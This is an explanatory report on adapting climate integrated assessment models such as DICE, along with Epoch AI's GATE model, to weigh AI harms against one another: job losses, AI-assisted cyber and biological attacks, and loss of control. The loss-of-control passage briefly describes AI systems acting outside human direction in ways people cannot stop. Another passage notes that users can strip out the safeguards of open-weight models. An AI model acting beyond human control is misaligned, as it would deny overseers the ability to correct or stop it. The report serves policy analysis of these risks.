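# Comparing different kinds of AI harm with integrated assessment models

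## How climate integrated assessment works

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that combines knowledge from several fields to trace a human activity to its effects and the cost of those effects. The best-known IAMs concern climate change. They start with the growth of the world economy, calculate the resulting emissions, warming and damage, and express the damage in money so that a government can compare it with the cost of prevention.

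A government with one safety budget for artificial intelligence has a similar problem. Workers may lose their jobs to AI, criminals or hostile states may use it to mount attacks, and AI systems may escape their operators' control. Money spent on one of these dangers is not available for the other two, so officials need to be able to roughly compare them. This is hard because a lost salary, a disabled hospital network and a machine that nobody can switch off have no obvious unit in common. Climate economists started with a similarly mixed list of harms, such as failed crops, heat deaths and flooded coasts, and combined them into a single figure.

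Integrated assessment can be applied to problems other than climate. Bosetti (2021), in *Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change*, traces the method to an American research program of the early 1970s on supersonic aircraft, which studied how exhaust from a projected fleet would affect the ozone layer and, in turn, people, plants and animals. Modelers have since built IAMs for acid rain and biodiversity loss. Whether one could be built for AI depends on what goes into each link of the chain, which the climate version illustrates.

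### From output to temperature

The usual teaching example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work with such models, published the first version in 1992. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023, and the working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives more of the numbers used in the equations. DICE treats the whole world as one economy producing one good and moves forward in five-year steps.

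Each step begins with output, Y:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings), L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, meaning how much a given amount of capital and labor can produce. Population and productivity come from outside projections. Capital depends on saving in earlier periods.

Economic output produces emissions. In 2020 industry emitted about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every $1,000 of output, a ratio that at first falls by 1.5% a year as technology improves. Land use and other greenhouse gases add to the total. The model represents policy with the emissions-control rate μ, the share of emissions that society avoids. Barrage and Nordhaus put the world's present policies at about 5%, equivalent to a global carbon price of about $6 a tonne.

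The next equations track how much of the carbon stays in the air. DICE-2023 divides each year's emissions among four imaginary reservoirs that empty at different speeds. The reservoirs empty more slowly as emissions accumulate, because oceans and land absorb carbon less readily once they have already taken up a lot. In the comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the atmosphere after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

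Carbon in the air then traps heat. The amount of heat trapped rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so every doubling adds the same amount, 3.93 watts per square meter, and eventually warms the planet by 3.0 °C. DICE splits this warming into a part that responds over about four years and a part that responds over more than two centuries, so a tonne emitted today affects temperatures, and therefore incomes, for generations.

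### From temperature to damage

A damage function is the equation that turns a physical or technical change into a loss of income or welfare. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, describe it as the piece that sits between the climate module and the economic module and translates degrees into money. The one in DICE-2023 is short:

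Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is the rise in average global temperature from 1765 to a given year, in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the share of world output lost in that year. Because the loss grows with the square of T, doubling the warming from 2 °C to 4 °C quadruples the loss, from 1.39% of output to 5.55%. In an economy producing $100 trillion a year, those losses are about $1.4 trillion and $5.5 trillion. Each further degree also adds more to the loss than the one before. Going from 2 °C to 3 °C adds 1.7 percentage points, and going from 3 °C to 4 °C adds 2.4. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the equation to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and advise against using it much beyond that.

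Barrage and Nordhaus derived the coefficient from their estimate of the loss at a single temperature, 3 °C. They started with 1.62% of output, from a synthesis of published damage studies. To this they added 1% from a separate study of tipping points (abrupt shifts in the climate system, such as the collapse of an ice sheet) and 0.5% on their own judgment, for effects that the literature leaves out or cannot yet measure. The total is 3.12%, and dividing it by 3² gives 0.3467%, or 0.003467. Nordhaus has assumed the squared form since 1992, according to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026), which averages nine alternative curves instead.

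The published studies behind such a number also work through a chain of steps. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) reproduces diagrams from Diaz and Moore (2017) that show this chain for farming. Hotter weather changes crop yields. Farmers respond by changing varieties and planting dates, and recover part of the loss. Markets then adjust as growers switch crops, trade and prices change, and shoppers buy other products. The damage is the remaining loss in people's welfare plus the cost of adapting. DICE represents this whole process, for every sector and country, with a single curve.

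Barrage and Nordhaus also count losses beyond lost sales. They define consumption to include leisure, health and environmental services, and their damage estimate covers such things where researchers have estimated their value.

### Choosing a policy

Cutting emissions also costs money. In the working paper, the cost for 2020 as a share of world output is Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6, where μ is the share of emissions eliminated. Eliminating all emissions would have cost 10.9% of output that year, while eliminating half would have cost only 1.8%, because the cheapest cuts come first. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of eliminating all emissions to fall to 2.7% of output by 2100.

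What society has left in each period is (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y. It consumes part and invests the rest, and the model scores the whole path of consumption by its total welfare:

W = sum over all periods of L × Π × c^(1−η) / (1−η)

In this sum, c is consumption per person and L is the population. η sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer, so a loss to poor people counts for more than the same loss to rich people. Barrage and Nordhaus write it as ϕ and treat it as separate from people's dislike of risk, though many economists use one number for both. Π is the discount factor, which is smaller for periods further in the future.

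The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the value of future gains and losses relative to present ones. At 3% a year, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $23 today, which economists call its present value. DICE-2023 starts with a rate of 4.5%, which declines over time.

A solver then searches for the path of saving and emissions control that gives the highest W. Cutting emissions more now lowers consumption now but reduces the damage that would lower consumption later. At the optimum, one more dollar spent on cutting emissions would avoid exactly one dollar of damage, in present value. Barrage and Nordhaus compared that optimum with current policy and with a 2 °C cap on warming.

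| Policy | Emissions avoided in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policy, present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 3.6 °C | 4.4% | – |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 39% | 2.6 °C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Cap at 2 °C | 55% | 2.0 °C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The $120 trillion is slightly less than one year's world output. Reaching the optimum would require the global carbon price to rise from $6 a tonne to $115 by 2050. The 2 °C cap scores a little lower because the damage curve has no sudden jump at 2 °C for the cap to avoid. The cap also passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2% or the damage coefficient is about three times as large.

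### The cost of one more tonne

Ministries usually decide on things like a power station or a fuel standard, and rarely on a path for the whole century. For these decisions they need a price per metric ton of carbon dioxide, which is called the social cost of carbon. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) defines it, for a given year, as the present value of the future damage from one additional metric ton.

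To calculate the social cost of carbon, a modeler runs the same model twice, adding a small amount of carbon dioxide in one year of the second run and leaving everything else unchanged. The extra carbon dioxide makes the modeled world slightly warmer, and so slightly poorer, for a very long time. The modeler subtracts consumption in the second run from consumption in the first to find the loss in each later year, then discounts those losses, adds them up and divides by the number of extra tonnes. As a made-up example, if one tonne cost the world $1 a year for a hundred years, its social cost at a discount rate of 3% would be about $32. Real losses grow with the economy and with the warming already under way, rather than staying level.

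DICE gets to the same quantity through a ratio of derivatives:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

The top of the fraction is the change in welfare from one more tonne of emissions, E. The bottom is the change in welfare from one more dollar of consumption, C. Dividing the first by the second converts a loss of welfare, which has no natural unit, into dollars, so it can be compared with a construction budget. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $66 a tonne under current policy and $50 along the optimal path (in 2019 dollars). The second figure is lower because a tonne does less harm in a world that will warm less. Cai (2025) explains in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the social cost of carbon on the optimal path equals the best carbon tax, provided the control rate has not hit one of its limits.

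The standard version of DICE follows a single path built from central estimates. Other modelers run their models many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random, and report an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports an average of this kind, $185 a tonne, using a newer model called GIVE and a discount rate of 2%. The middle 90% of its results run from $44 to $413.

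### Two families of climate model

The name "integrated assessment model" covers two rather different kinds of tool, and only the cost-benefit kind produces a damage total. DICE is a cost-benefit model, as are FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) and PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect). *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) singles out these three as especially influential. They are small models, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) notes that modelers typically run them in a spreadsheet.

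DICE, FUND and PAGE serve the same purpose but use different damage functions. Diaz and Moore compared older versions of the three and found that 4 °C of warming cost about 4% of world output in DICE and PAGE but about 1% in FUND. FUND adds up damages sector by sector and shows a net gain below 2.5 °C, from better harvests and lower heating bills. The PAGE curve steepens after 3 °C, where its designers assumed a risk of abrupt climate change. Much of the gap came from FUND's assumption that societies become less vulnerable as they grow richer. When Diaz and Moore applied the same vulnerability assumption to all three models, the spread at 4 °C shrank by roughly a factor of three.

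The other family consists of detailed process models, such as the Dutch model IMAGE. These represent power plants, fuels, farmland and forests region by region, and they supply the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses in its reports. Bosetti separates the two families by purpose. A cost-benefit model can be used to find the best temperature, while a detailed process model usually takes a temperature target as given and finds the cheapest mix of technologies that meets it. Carbon Brief points out that most of these larger models do not count the economic damage from warming, so they cannot be used to judge whether a target is worth the cost of meeting it. A government comparing AI harms with one another needs estimates of damage, which the cost-benefit models provide.

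### What an AI version would need

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE-2023 to estimate AI's effect on warming. They found that, under weak climate policy, AI would add 0.1 °C to warming by 2100 if its economic effect resembles that of earlier information technology, and 0.8 °C if it resembles a new industrial revolution. The resulting climate costs would cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. The study puts AI's benefits and one of its side effects on the same scale, and an integrated assessment model for AI would have to do this for many side effects. But the study leaves out the distribution of income, and its damage function covers only the climate. No known model values the following three harms together.

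Labor disruption is workers' loss of jobs, earnings or bargaining power because AI does their work. Employers and consumers may gain from the same change, so total output can rise while many people become poorer.

Weapons misuse means people using AI to build or use weapons, including cyberweapons. The harm ranges from computer break-ins that cost a company a week of business to a biological attack that kills a great many people.

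Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot easily stop or reverse. This harm can happen without anyone intending it. A mild case might require an expensive cleanup, while in the worst case people would permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

To weigh these against each other as DICE weighs warming against the cost of preventing it, a modeler would have to supply six parts.

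1. A driver, the quantity that sets everything else moving. In DICE it is tonnes of carbon dioxide. For AI it might be computing power, the abilities of the best systems or how widely people use them, and the same measure may not suit all three harms.
2. A damage function for each harm, to say how much worse things get as the driver rises. Barrage and Nordhaus could start from a shelf of published estimates for 3 °C of warming.
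3. A common unit. DICE uses consumption, with health and nature converted into it. Lost wages are in dollars from the start; lost lives and lost self-government are not.
4. A rule for time, since a layoff this year and a catastrophe in forty years need a rate of exchange.
5. A rule for extreme outcomes. Expected value is the simplest candidate, and it treats a certain loss of $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad.
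6. A rule for adding up. Crop losses and flood losses can mostly go into one sum, but AI harms may feed one another, and a large enough disaster of one kind would leave less for the others to destroy.

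## Modeling AI progress and its effects on jobs and income

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, has built some of these six parts. The paper *GATE* (2025) presents the institute's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. The model starts with money spent on AI and calculates how much computing power it buys, what work the resulting AI systems can do, and how much more the world economy then produces. Part of the extra output is spent on more AI, and the cycle repeats.

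### From investment to effective compute

Engineers count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. A count of operations alone understates progress, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer of them. GATE's driver is therefore effective compute, C, which adjusts for software:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI hardware can perform in a year. S is software efficiency, which equals 1 at the start of 2025. When S reaches 2, every chip does the work of two. The stock then changes each year as follows:

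change in C = (g × C) − (0.3 × C) + (I × H × S)

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, initially 70% a year. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that wears out or fails each year. I is investment in new chips, and H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips can perform. Better hardware helps only new purchases, but better software also improves chips already installed, so at the starting rates effective compute would grow by 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip.

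H initially grows by 27.5% a year, so hardware and software progress together cut the cost of effective compute by more than half annually. Research spending has a weak effect on the speed of both. Doubling the hardware research budget makes hardware progress about 10% faster. Each doubling of software efficiency slows later software gains by about a fifth, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Buying chips very quickly is expensive in the model, since a chip factory takes roughly two years to build.

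### From compute to automated tasks

Developers use compute to train AI systems and then to run them (inference). Training is a one-time cost, while inference costs money at every use. GATE ranks all human work tasks from easiest to hardest to automate, and the size of the largest training run determines how far up the ranking AI can go. Extra inference can let a given system automate harder tasks, much as a chess program plays better with more time to search.

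With Epoch AI's default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share begins to rise when capability reaches about 10^30.6 effective FLOP, and hits 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log X − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and X is the training compute of the best system, including the boost from inference. Each tenfold increase in X automates about another 15% of tasks.

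The least well-supported number here is the upper threshold, 10^36.5. It comes from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the computation performed by human brains and by evolution. Epoch AI lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41, a hundred-million-fold range. The lower threshold also looks doubtful. GATE's starting training run, even with the maximum inference boost, falls short of it by a factor of more than 200, so in the default settings the AI of early 2025 automates nothing new. That is hard to reconcile with an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

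Once AI can do a task, the number of "digital workers" available for it is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute each worker needs. Each worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, could replace 30 million people at the easiest task. Replacing one person at the hardest would take 33 chips, or $1 million of hardware at about $30,000 a chip. If costs kept falling at GATE's initial rate, the same worker would need about $20,000 of hardware five years later.

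### From automation to output, and back to investment

GATE's production equation resembles the one in DICE, with a mixture of human and digital labor, J, in place of the number of workers:

Y = A × J^0.65 × K^0.35

J = (average of j^−0.65 over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

In the second line, j is the amount of labor, human or AI, on one task. The negative exponent makes tasks depend on one another, so a million digital accountants cannot make up for a lack of electricians. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect. Productivity, A, stays constant, so AI in this model adds workers but makes no discoveries outside computing.

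In GATE, a single planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the path with the highest total welfare, using nearly the same formula as DICE, with a discount rate of 5% a year and an η of 1.45. The formula is applied to the consumption of one representative household, so a gain to a shareholder adds as much to total welfare as an equal gain to a laid-off clerk.

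### What a default run produces

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default version of GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth passes 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The model's planner immediately invests 24% of world output in AI, or about $25 trillion in 2025. Actual purchases of AI chips that year were tens of billions of dollars a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

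Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They tried three optional features that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who think automation may stall at 30% of tasks, and workers who cannot change jobs. Even with all three switched on, the model's economy grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. They take this as a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI will cause explosive growth or that it cannot.

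The finding that growth speeds up well before full automation seems fairly sturdy, given how many constraints on growth the modelers included. The dates and percentages are less reliable. Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not the institute's forecasts, and that the solver sometimes fails to find the best path. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, describes two simplifications that have opposite effects. The model leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes growth too slow, and lets software replace all human labor without robots, which makes growth too fast. The technical paper adds that training data may run out, that new kinds of human work may appear, and that competing companies will not behave like one benevolent planner.

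The larger gap for comparing harms is that GATE includes no way for AI to go wrong and hurt people, such as through weapons misuse or loss of control. Its results cover output, consumption, investment, training runs and the share of automated tasks. A user can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but the cap can only make the model's household poorer because the model contains no attack or accident for it to prevent. A carbon tax in DICE would have the same effect if the damage coefficient were zero.

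Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that the model includes the good side effects of AI research, such as ideas that spread to other companies, but not the bad ones, among which he lists weapons, biohazards and political instability. Since companies do not pay for these harms, he argues, it is not obvious that they do too little research, and slowing down might be good for society. He calls studying such distortions the easiest next step. *On not feeling the AGI* objects more bluntly that the model ignores "the chance we lose control or all die."

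### GATE's inputs against later measurements

Epoch AI also collects data on chips, training runs and prices, so researchers can now check some of GATE's inputs against the institute's newer figures.

| Quantity | GATE's default | Later measurement by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Spending on AI | $25 trillion in 2025 | tens of billions of dollars a quarter, on chips alone |
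| Fall in the cost of computing, or of a given AI ability | a little over 2-fold a year, per unit of effective compute | very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, for a given ability |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total stock of AI compute has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

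The two figures in the cost row measure different things. GATE's twofold decline is in the cost of a unit of effective compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates the decline in the cost of getting an AI system to a given level of ability, which also falls when a better-trained system needs fewer steps. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) to correctly answer roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the number of tokens did, about threefold in eight months.

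GATE can produce declines of this size for some tasks. When a task is still slightly beyond the largest training run, a tenfold larger run cuts the inference compute it needs a hundredfold. Once the run is large enough, further savings come only from cheaper compute. A single average therefore obscures large differences between tasks, and measured declines do vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly decline on one set of math problems and a 3.23-fold decline on another. Epoch AI's figures for different performance milestones range from 9-fold to 900-fold.

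These corrections move GATE's automation dates in opposite directions. The price of a given level of AI ability is falling faster than the price of effective compute alone would suggest, which brings automation closer. But the world is investing perhaps a hundredth of what GATE's planner would, which delays it. There is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Whether compute can do the job of temperature

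Temperature is a good input to a climate damage function because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and the same warming affects crops, coasts and health. Effective compute has some of the same appeal. It is one number, companies pay for it, and governments can count and tax chips. Decades of evidence also support GATE's simple link from compute to ability, since AI systems trained with more compute have tended to perform better.

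Computing power has also become a less accurate measure of how much AI work the world can do. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, but their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A modeler who assumed that both grew at the same rate as computing power would have underestimated agent capacity at the end of that year by almost half.

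The larger problem comes later in the chain, because weapons misuse depends on who can get a capable system and what that system will refuse to do. One company can limit a very capable model to vetted customers while another releases a slightly weaker open-weight model, which anyone may download and whose safeguards users can strip out. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. So a dangerous ability may spread even when the largest training run stops growing. If using it cost $50,000 at first and the price fell 5- to 10-fold each year, it would cost between $500 and $2,000 after two years.

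More capable AI systems also do not necessarily cause more harm right away. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model. This evidence is thin because it covers only a few months and only the incidents that ordinary people notice.

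Loss of control is even less tied to compute. It depends on alignment, meaning how closely a system's behavior matches what its developers intend, and on how much authority people give it. Two systems trained with the same amount of compute could differ widely in both. More compute might even reduce the risk if developers used it for testing and monitoring. A curve that estimated the risk of loss of control directly from training compute would leave out these factors.

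Climate models have a milder version of the problem, since damage at a given temperature depends on how well people can protect themselves. Ye and colleagues show one way to handle it in their August 2026 version of DICE, where AI capital raises emissions through its own energy use and through faster growth, but also makes society less vulnerable to warming (by improving flood forecasts, for example). If AI's economic effect resembles that of earlier information technology, the climate costs it causes amount to a permanent loss of 2.73% of consumption under weak climate policy and with no AI-assisted adaptation. The loss falls to 1.59% with adaptation, and to 0.28% with both adaptation and the best carbon tax.

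An AI version could start with effective compute, as DICE starts with emissions, and give each harm its own intermediate measure. For labor disruption, this might be the share of work that employers have handed to AI. For weapons misuse, it might be the number of people who can gain a dangerous ability despite safeguards. For loss of control, it might be the number of AI systems acting with little supervision and an estimate of how often they act against instructions. Only the labor measure has anything like a published model.

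### Why output can rise while workers lose

GATE offers two settings for what happens to workers when AI takes over their tasks. The default is perfect reallocation, in which workers move instantly and at no cost to tasks that AI cannot yet do. The alternative is complete displacement, in which each worker can do only one task and leaves the labor force permanently once AI can do it.

As a rough illustration using GATE's default exponents, suppose AI takes over 40% of tasks and supplies unlimited free labor for them, while the amount of ordinary capital stays the same. Under perfect reallocation, output rises by 132%, because the freed workers fill shortages in the remaining tasks. Under complete displacement, output still rises by 67%. If competing employers paid people what they add to output, wages in the surviving jobs would grow to 2.8 times their old level, and the other 40% of workers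 would earn nothing. The income of GATE's representative household would rise by 67%.

GATE does not calculate wages. Other models do, and their results can be much worse for workers. Korinek and Suh (2024) modeled a transition, completed within 20 years, to AI that can do every job. According to the summary in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), output growth in their baseline rises to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Human labor is valuable partly because it is scarce, and in their model it stops being scarce once machines can do nearly everything.

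### What a lost job costs

A labor damage function needs an estimate of the loss per displaced worker. GATE's settings give only the extremes, but economists have measured what happened to people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare the earnings of men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with those of similar men who kept theirs. The men who were laid off had worked for at least three years at a company with 50 or more employees. Mass layoffs are useful here because a company that closes a plant dismisses good and bad workers alike, so the workers' own abilities explain less of their later losses. Over 20 years, with losses discounted at 5% a year, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6%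 when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

Most of them found other work, but at lower pay, and their earnings never fully caught up. Someone who earned nothing for the same 20 years would lose about 12.5 years of earnings at that discount rate. The measured losses are therefore at 11% to 22% on a scale where GATE's perfect reallocation is 0% and its complete displacement is 100%.

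Job loss also shortens lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked Pennsylvania employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after a mass layoff were 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their yearly risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. A lasting increase of that size would shorten the life of a man who lost his job at 40 by 1.0 to 1.5 years. Mortality tended to rise most among men whose earnings fell furthest.

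At a normal death rate of 4 in 1,000 a year, 4,000 out of a million workers would die in a year. If all million lost their jobs and their death rate rose by 50% to 100%, there would be 2,000 to 4,000 extra deaths in the first year.

Both studies cover established male employees, many of them in manufacturing, in a country where health insurance often comes with the job. Their estimates may be too high for people who had held their jobs for less time or who live in countries with stronger safety nets. They may also be too low for job losses caused by AI, because a steelworker laid off in 1982 could look for work that was not being automated at the same time, and workers displaced by AI may not be able to.

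### What AI has done to jobs so far

Early evidence on how AI affects jobs and pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The two results could both be true if companies mostly keep existing workers' jobs and pay unchanged but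 hire fewer beginners. The studies also cover different countries and periods, which may explain some of the difference.

In a 2026 working paper, Verschuere and Cameron find a larger effect. They estimate that US employment in the most exposed sectors is about 2.9 million below its pre-pandemic path, again mainly because of reduced hiring. Productivity in these sectors is 11 percentage points higher than before 2022, and wages have lagged behind. By their measure, AI exposure explains about 70% of the differences in productivity gains between sectors, but this is a correlation across a limited number of sectors. The same sectors also went through a pandemic hiring boom and a rise in interest rates, so AI probably did not cause all of these changes.

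### From AI adoption to lost income

Verschuere and Cameron also link what AI can do to the number of jobs lost, which GATE does not. They begin with "workflow completeness," the share of a job's tasks that AI can carry out from start to finish. Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, limits how much AI can speed up a job. If a fifth of the work must stay human, the whole job can go at most five times faster, however fast the AI is. Their ceilings are about 12% for construction, 68% for information, technology and finance, and 75% for customer service.

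How quickly an industry approaches its ceiling then depends on the speed of four steps. AI has to become able to do the work, companies have to provide the tools, employees have to reorganize their work around them, and employers have to cut jobs. Verschuere and Cameron argue that economists focus too much on the technology. They say that reorganization drives productivity and that employers have barely begun to cut jobs.

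They forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run, and that about 20 million jobs will be lost. They conclude that the gains more than cover the harm and that existing public programs could support the people who lose work. The $2 trillion would come to $100,000 for each lost job. But they say the gains so far are going to the companies that sell AI and those that buy it. Both men disclose that they work for a trading firm that may hold stakes in AI companies.

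Verschuere and Cameron also disagree most sharply with GATE about these ceilings. They hold that better AI will not raise them, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on personal relationships. In GATE, AI eventually takes over every task. Capable robots or looser licensing rules would bring outcomes closer to GATE's, and 20 million would then be an intermediate figure rather than the final one.

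With a number of displaced workers and a loss for each, the simplest labor damage function is:

income lost = (D × y) + (E × p × t)

In the first term, D is the number of people who lose their jobs and y is the number of years of earnings each of them loses. In the second term, E is the number of people who keep their jobs but lose bargaining power, p is the share of pay they lose, and t is the number of years the loss lasts. For 20 million lost jobs, the first term gives the following totals.

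| What happens to displaced workers | Years of earnings lost per worker | Total for 20 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reallocation | 0 | 0 |
| As after past layoffs, unemployment below 6% | 1.4 | 28 million years |
| As after past layoffs, unemployment above 8% | 2.8 | 56 million years |
| Complete displacement for 20 years | 12.5 | 250 million years |

Like the DICE curve, this one gets steeper, since each layoff does more damage when unemployment is already high. One million layoffs in a strong job market would cost workers 1.4 million years of earnings. Two million layoffs that pushed unemployment above 8% would cost them 5.6 million years, four times as much. The speed of job losses therefore matters as well as their total. Twenty million jobs lost over three decades, largely through retirement, would do far less harm than the same number lost in five years.

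The biggest problem with using the table's 20 million this way is that it is a count of jobs rather than dismissed people. If companies shrink mainly by not hiring, many of those who lose out are young people who never had the job, and the layoff studies do not measure their losses. The second term is even more uncertain, but it could be large. A 2% pay loss for 50 million workers over ten years would add 10 million years of lost income, more than a third of the loss from 20 million layoffs in a strong job market.

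Deaths should stay in a separate column for now. If all 20 million people resembled the Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs at 40, they would lose 20 to 30 million years of life in total. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because many would be younger, would have spent less time with their employer, or would never have been laid off. Neither column yet gives extra weight to poor households' losses.

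## Estimating the damage from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks

The labor estimate multiplied a number of workers by a loss for each. An estimate for weapons misuse needs a third factor, because many attacks fail. Risk analysts multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the average harm from a success (h). People would make some of these attempts without AI, so the harm that AI adds is a difference:

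added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The first product describes a world with AI and the second a world without it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers would make 10 attempts a year without AI, each with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 2%, expected deaths rise to 15 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 3,000 a year, so AI adds 2,000. The extra attempts alone would add 500, and the higher chance of success alone would add 1,000. The other 500 come from the extra attempts also having the higher chance of success. In most years nobody would die, because an attack would succeed about once every ten years without AI and once every three years with it.

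The evidence for each input is much better for cyberattacks than for biological ones.

| Input | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Crime surveys, breach reports | Very few cases on record |
| Chance of success | Incident records, tests of AI on simulated networks | Trials covering part of the work, expert forecasts |
| Harm per success | Insurance claims, company losses | Scenarios |

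### A calculation for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into the formula for cyberattacks. AI companies set their own limits on dangerous abilities, and outsiders can hardly compare the wording. The paper translates those limits into expected harm per year.

The cybercrime estimate starts from a world without AI in which cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. That figure comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with global spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the total among ten kinds of attack, three of which appear here.

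| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm without AI | Harm AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover by phishing | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | about $0.01 billion |
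| All ten kinds | | | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The phishing estimate assumes that AI adds 20%, or 16 million, to the number of attempts and that 12% of the new ones succeed. At $10,000 in damage per successful attempt, the total is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

This estimate is lower than the paper's formula would give. The formula compares total damage with AI to total damage without it, so it should include any rise in the success rate of the 80 million attempts that criminals would have made anyway. If those also succeeded 12% of the time, AI would add $35.2 billion in damage through phishing alone. Making the same correction for the six kinds of attack where the paper expects AI to raise the success rate increases the total from $68 billion to about $164 billion. The lower figure assumes that established criminals gain nothing from AI, which is hard to believe.

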